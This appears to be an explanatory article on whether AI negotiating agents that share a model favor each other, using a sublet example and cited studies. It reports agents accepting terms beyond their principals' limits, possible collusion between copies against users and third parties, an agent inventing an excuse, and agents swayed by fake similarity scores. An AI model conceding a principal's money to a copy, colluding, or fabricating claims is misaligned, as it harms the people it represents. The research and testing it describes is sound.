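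It can also compare the rent, dates and deposit in a table before it reads the messages, so that style influences the choice less. The table should not show which model each applicant's agent runs. A separate model could also rewrite all the messages in one style. According to Żatuchin's summary of *Beyond the Surface*, this reduced self-preference by a third to a half. But the rewriting model might turn an ambiguous term like "biweekly" into "every two weeks", so the agent should take the terms from the original messages.

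A company that deploys many agents can run the own-model test itself, using offers like those its agents will read. The test should include at least five models, each as both writer and selector. The other models' choices are needed to tell whether the company's agent favors its own model's messages or those messages appeal to every model.

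## Testing whether a shared model changes the bargain

An agent that prefers its own model's prose may still not pay more for it. Researchers have to let agents bargain and examine the resulting deals to find out whether copies of a model give each other better terms.

### More deals, different prices and broken limits

Sharing a model could change a negotiation in several ways, and only some of them harm a principal. In the second version of the sublet, Ana would accept €900 a month and Ben would pay up to €1,100.

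| What changes | Example | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| The agents reach more deals | Two copies settle at €1,000 where other agents would have walked away | Usually nobody |
| They split the gain differently | Ben pays €1,050 instead of €950 | Ben, by as much as Ana gains |
| They agree outside a principal's limit | Ben's agent accepts €1,150 | Ben, who would have preferred no deal |

More deals can come with worse prices, so a tester needs a figure that combines the two. Counting a failed negotiation as zero,

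average gain = deal rate × average gain in the deals that close

Suppose Ben's agent closes 80 percent of such negotiations with other models, at an average rent of €950. His average gain is €120 a month (0.8 × 150) and Ana's is €40. With copies of itself, his agent closes 90 percent. If the average rent is €960, Ben gains €126 and Ana gains €54, so both are better off. If it is €1,000, each gains €90, so Ben's gain falls by a quarter even though more negotiations succeed.

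A buyer can close most deals and still bargain poorly, as Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) found in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own offers as a buyer, it closed 99.8 percent of deals but saved only about $6 of its budget per attempt. When a formula raised its offers steadily from half the budget to all of it, only 67 percent of deals closed, but the average saving was $41. The same formula left DeepSeek-v3.2 worse off because just 12 percent of its deals closed.

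### Every model as buyer and as seller

The test works like the one for text. Every model acts as buyer and as seller against every model, with the same items and the same private limits. In an invented example with two models, the deal rates are:

| | Seller A | Seller B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer A | **90%** | 82% |
| Buyer B | 80% | **80%** |

Same-model pairs close 85 percent of deals on average and mixed pairs close 81 percent, so the same-model premium is 4 points. Testing only buyer A would have shown a premium of 8 points, and testing only buyer B none. As with text, a real test needs at least five models.

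Prices are harder to interpret. If both agents concede faster to a copy, the buyer's agent raises its offers faster and the seller's agent lowers its price faster, so the final price may not change. The tester should record how much each agent concedes in each round. It also helps to compare prices only for items that sold in both kinds of pair. Any extra deals between copies probably involve items with little room between the buyer's and seller's limits, and including them could shift the average price even if the agents bargained as usual.

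A tester can separate the effect of sharing a model from the effect of knowing about it by running every pairing three times. In one run the tester tells the agents nothing about each other's model, in another it tells both that the models are the same, and in another it tells both that they differ. Some of these labels will be false, which is useful because a real counterparty can also lie about its model.

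### What 15,000 negotiations show

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a tournament with this design but without the identity labels. Five models haggled over 600 products for up to ten rounds each, with the seller naming the first price. For 400 of the products, the buyer's limit was above the seller's, so a deal could benefit both. These are the percentages of those negotiations that ended in a deal:

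| Buyer | Seller: o3 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | **99.3** | 99.0 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 96.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 98.8 | **96.5** | 98.5 | 95.8 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 96.8 | 92.3 | **95.0** | 95.5 | 90.3 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 91.5 | 83.0 | 85.3 | **89.0** | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91.5 | 87.5 | 98.8 | 97.0 | **97.0** |

Same-model pairs closed 95.4 percent of deals and mixed pairs closed 93.5 percent, a difference of 1.8 points. Much of the difference comes from DeepSeek, whose closing rate with its copy was 4.5 points higher than its overall record as buyer and seller would predict. o3 and GPT-4.1 showed no same-model advantage. Chance could also explain the result. Of the 120 possible ways to match the five buyers one-to-one with the five sellers, 13 give a difference at least as large, for a p-value of about 0.11.

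Buyers kept about 37 percent of the available gain whether or not the two agents ran the same model, and no model's share against its copy differed by more than about 1.5 percentage points from what its other results would predict. Sharing a model is therefore unlikely to have given buyers or sellers as a group a large advantage. Buyers and sellers could still have favored their copies, because concessions on both sides could cancel out.

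The opponent's skill mattered far more than whether the agents shared a model. A GPT-4.1 buyer kept 39 percent of the gain against its copy, 47 percent against DeepSeek and 20 percent against o3. A tester who compared only the results against the copy and o3 would have mistaken o3's hard bargaining for favoritism between the GPT-4.1 agents.

For the other 200 products, any deal would break at least one side's limit. GPT-4.1 sellers still accepted less than their minimum in 11.5 percent of negotiations with o3 buyers, and Gemini-2.5-Flash sellers did so in 9.5 percent. o3 sellers never did so with o3 buyers. Judging from the published averages, DeepSeek was the only seller that broke its limit when the buyer ran the same model, in about four of 200 negotiations. Most of the broken limits therefore seem to result from pressure by a stronger bargainer.

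Oh and colleagues found a clearer pattern among older models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash generally closed more deals with models from their own series than with those from the other, though GPT-4o-mini was an exception. GPT-4o did so in four of five kinds of market, and the two Gemini models did so in all five. This can't be because one series had more easygoing sellers, since they would have raised the deal rate for buyers from both series. Oh and colleagues suggest that similar training gives models compatible styles of negotiation.

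The two Gemini models in the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues don't show that pattern. Their deal rate with each other was one to two points lower than their overall records would predict. Together, the two studies are consistent with a small increase in deals between copies or related models, but neither shows that such agents give away more of their principals' money. All the models compared date from 2025 or earlier.

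### Anthropic's office market

In Project Deal, the market in which Claude agents traded for Anthropic's employees, the average price across the experiment was $18.63 when an Opus agent sold to another Opus agent and $24.18 when it sold to a Haiku agent. The difference of more than $5 might at first look like favoritism, with Opus giving its copies a discount.

A simpler explanation is that Haiku bargains less well. When Anthropic compared sales of the same item across runs, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, and an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller. Some of the remaining gap may be because the two kinds of pair traded different goods. Anthropic estimated separate effects for the buyer's model and the seller's model, but did not estimate the effect of both agents running the same model. Every agent was a Claude model, so nobody can tell from these sales whether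 Opus would have treated an equally skilled agent from another developer differently.

The seller's remark about "a fellow Claude" is weak evidence too, because the listing that Anthropic published gave no asking price to compare with the $3. Agents in this market also made things up. One agent, while arranging for an employee to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that Claude was role-playing a person chatting online. The "fellow Claude" remark may have been similar role-play that cost the seller no money.

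People may not notice when their agents get them worse terms. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals by Opus agents scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, even though Haiku got worse prices. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred the results of the Haiku run. If Ben's agent conceded too much to a copy of itself, he would probably have to compare prices to find out.

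Telling an agent to bargain hard may not help. Buyers who asked for aggressive negotiation paid about the same as other buyers, and the effect on sellers' prices mostly disappeared after Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices of sellers who asked for it.

### Telling agents that they are alike

Two copies might also cooperate because each expects the other to make the same decision. Researchers often study this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, yet both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect.

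An agent that thinks its opponent reasons as it does may see the choice differently. Let b be the chance that if one cooperating player switches to defecting, the other switches too. A player that considers switching can then expect

b · 1 + (1 − b) · 3 = 3 − 2b

If b is above one half, this is less than the 2 points from cooperating. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) develop a general version of this calculation and find the same threshold for their game. The reasoning is controversial because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Someone who considers only what a choice causes would defect even against an exact copy.

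In the experiments, nine models were told how similar the other player was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. Six models went from always defecting at 0 percent to always cooperating at 100 percent, with full cooperation starting between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 percent of the time at a score of 80 but stopped cooperating at higher scores. These rates are rough because they are based on ten answers per score.

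The models' written reasoning often mentioned their own payoff and rarely mentioned the welfare of both players. This suggests that the models cooperated out of self-interest rather than loyalty to a similar agent. Kundu and colleagues also cite a study by Za, Panos and Cuheln, which found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason the same way, not on whether both players ran the same model.

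The models often gave too much weight to the scores. Kundu and colleagues sometimes told them that a score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which don't predict how a player will behave. Only the DeepSeek and Gemma models mostly ignored such scores, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 percent. Ben's agent might therefore concede something because of a false or irrelevant claim of similarity. The researchers warn that people could use made-up scores to manipulate agents.

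Haggling over rent is only partly like this game. Ana and Ben both gain if their agents settle instead of holding out until the talks fail, and the agents could find it easier to settle if each expects the other to make the same decision. But a lower rent benefits Ben at Ana's expense, and running the same model gives neither agent a reason to accept the end of the rent range that is worse for its client.

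### What names and labels do

Being told that the other player is a copy can also reduce cooperation. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had pairs of models play a public goods game for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 10 points, put some into a shared pool and kept the rest. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally, so a player that contributed C when the total was T received

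(10 − C) + 1.6T/2

Each point a player contributed lowered that player's payoff by 0.2 points and raised the other player's by 0.8. Depending on the condition, the models were told either that they were playing another AI agent or, falsely, that they were playing themselves.

Telling a model that it was playing against a copy of itself changed average contributions by up to about 4 points. Three of the four models tended to give less to a supposed copy when instructed to put collective welfare first, and more when instructed to put their own payoff first. In one pairing, Claude Sonnet 4 with the selfish instructions gave 3.9 points more to a supposed copy, but 0.3 points less after Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name every round.

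They also had groups of four real copies play each other. When the instructions favored the common good, Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more per round if it was told the others were copies. The players were copies in both conditions, so this result shows the effect of the name, not of sharing a model.

In larger groups, labels showing each agent's model family can divide agents even when they share a goal. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 9 to 25 agents from several model families a common task, such as electing a leader. No agent had a private goal or gained anything by supporting its own family. Agents formed factions by family in every experiment with labels and never formed them without labels. Labeled groups needed about 30 percent more rounds and succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared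 with 96 percent for unlabeled groups.

The factions followed the labels even when the labels were false, and they also formed when the labels were only colors. The agents found messages from their own model family slightly more predictable, regardless of the labels, but this difference was too small to explain the factions. These were group tasks with open models, so the results don't show that Ana's agent would offer Ben's a lower rent after learning that both run the same model.

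Agents seem to favor their own group much less when they can keep some of what they're dividing. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Yujiao Chen (2026) put agents into groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold, then had each agent divide ten points between a member of its own group and a member of another. When the agent couldn't keep any points, the label alone typically led it to give its own group about 6 points more. When it could keep points, the difference fell to about 2.

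Past behavior had a stronger effect. After agents watched group members favor each other for ten rounds, favoritism increased by about another 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. If the record showed members treating both groups equally, favoritism nearly disappeared, and if it showed them favoring the other group, the agents also favored the other group. The stronger models also gave more weight to an individual's record than to its group. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no favoritism after ordinary play, though Astra did show favoritism when Chen gave it an invented history of strong favoritism.

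It's unclear which version of the task is closer to the sublet, because when Ben's agent concedes, it gives up Ben's money rather than its own. A label alone should have little effect if the agent guards that money as Chen's agents guarded their points, but the effect could be much larger if it treats giving the money away as no loss to itself. An agent that remembers earlier deals could also learn favoritism from seeing copies treat each other leniently. However, Chen's groups had arbitrary names, and nobody has tested this with model names in a negotiation.

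### Who gains when copies cooperate

Some cooperation between copies would be good for both Ana and Ben. Two agents that expect honesty from each other might reveal useful facts sooner, such as Ben's payday, and find a payment schedule that suits both. They might also waste less time on extreme opening offers. If they reach more deals at about the same average rent, neither principal has much reason to object.

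The case against softening is that Ben asked his agent for a low rent, not for a good relationship with Ana's agent. He loses if only his agent softens, which could easily happen if Ana's agent falsely claims to run the same model. The two agents may also have different instructions, and results from the public goods game suggest that the same label can make one agent more generous and the other less generous.

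Cooperation can also harm people outside the negotiation. Suppose Ana's neighbor is subletting a similar flat through another copy of the model. If the two landlords' agents expect each other to keep rents high, both may do so, and Ben would pay more for either flat. Kundu and colleagues warn about this kind of collusion against users and third parties.

These risks are a reason to hide model names from the agents, as Del Giudice and colleagues recommend, while keeping the names available to the system that manages them. In the sublet, Ana and Ben could tell each other directly which models they use. They would then know how much weight to give their agents' agreement, and the agents wouldn't see a label they could react to.

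Hiding the models' names is a problem if an agent needs to know what the other can do, but a description of its abilities would usually be enough. An agent may still mention its own model, as the buyer of the ping-pong balls did. A program can delete model names from messages, but the agent's writing style may also reveal the developer and is hard to remove.

### When copies need to differ

Two agents running the same model can make conflicting choices without any favoritism. Suppose Ben and Carla both want to view Ana's flat, and each has an agent choose one of three appointments without seeing the other's choice. If both agents run a model that picks the first appointment 80 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent of the time, they will choose the same one 66 percent of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). Random choices would match 33 percent of the time. If Carla's agent instead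 ran a model that favored the second appointment just as strongly, the agents would choose the same appointment only 17 percent of the time.

Trying again may not help, because if both agents respond to a clash by moving to the next appointment on the list, they clash again. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) and *The Symmetry Trap* both deal with copies that pick the same option when they should pick different ones. This problem may help explain why some mixed pairs did better than copies in the resource game described earlier.

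Ordinary haggling is less prone to this problem because the buyer and the seller have different roles. The same-model pairs in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament rarely got stuck. When the roles are identical, something outside the model has to break the tie. Ana's agent could assign the appointments, or a program could draw a random number for each applicant.

### Working out a limit from an agent's style

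A shared model can also help one side predict the other. *When Agents Shop for You* deals with a seller that infers a buyer's position from the style of the buyer's agent. The way an agent raises its offers is one possible clue. Bergemann and colleagues measure a buyer's concession rate, c, as the share of the remaining distance to its limit that it gives up in one round:

c = (next offer − current offer) / (limit − current offer)

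A seller who knows the usual value of c for a model can turn this around:

limit = current offer + (next offer − current offer) / c

Suppose Ben's agent offers €800 and then €950. If its model usually concedes half the remaining distance to the buyer's limit, Ben's limit is probably about €1,100. In the tournament, the average concession rate for buyers ranged from 0.47 for o3 to 0.67 for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Ben's limit would be about €1,119 at o3's rate and €1,024 at Gemini-2.5-Flash's, so knowing the model makes the estimate more precise. The estimate would still be rough, because an agent doesn't concede at the same rate in every round or every deal.

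If Ana's agent runs the same model as Ben's, she can practice by giving a copy the role of a tenant, trying different limits and seeing how its offers change. Ana would then get a better price because she can predict Ben's agent, even if her own agent treats copies the same as everyone else. If Ben's agent ran a different model, she could do the same once she had identified it, as long as she had access to it. Ben can make his agent harder to predict by having a program choose the size of each increase, with some randomness, and keep every offer below his limit.
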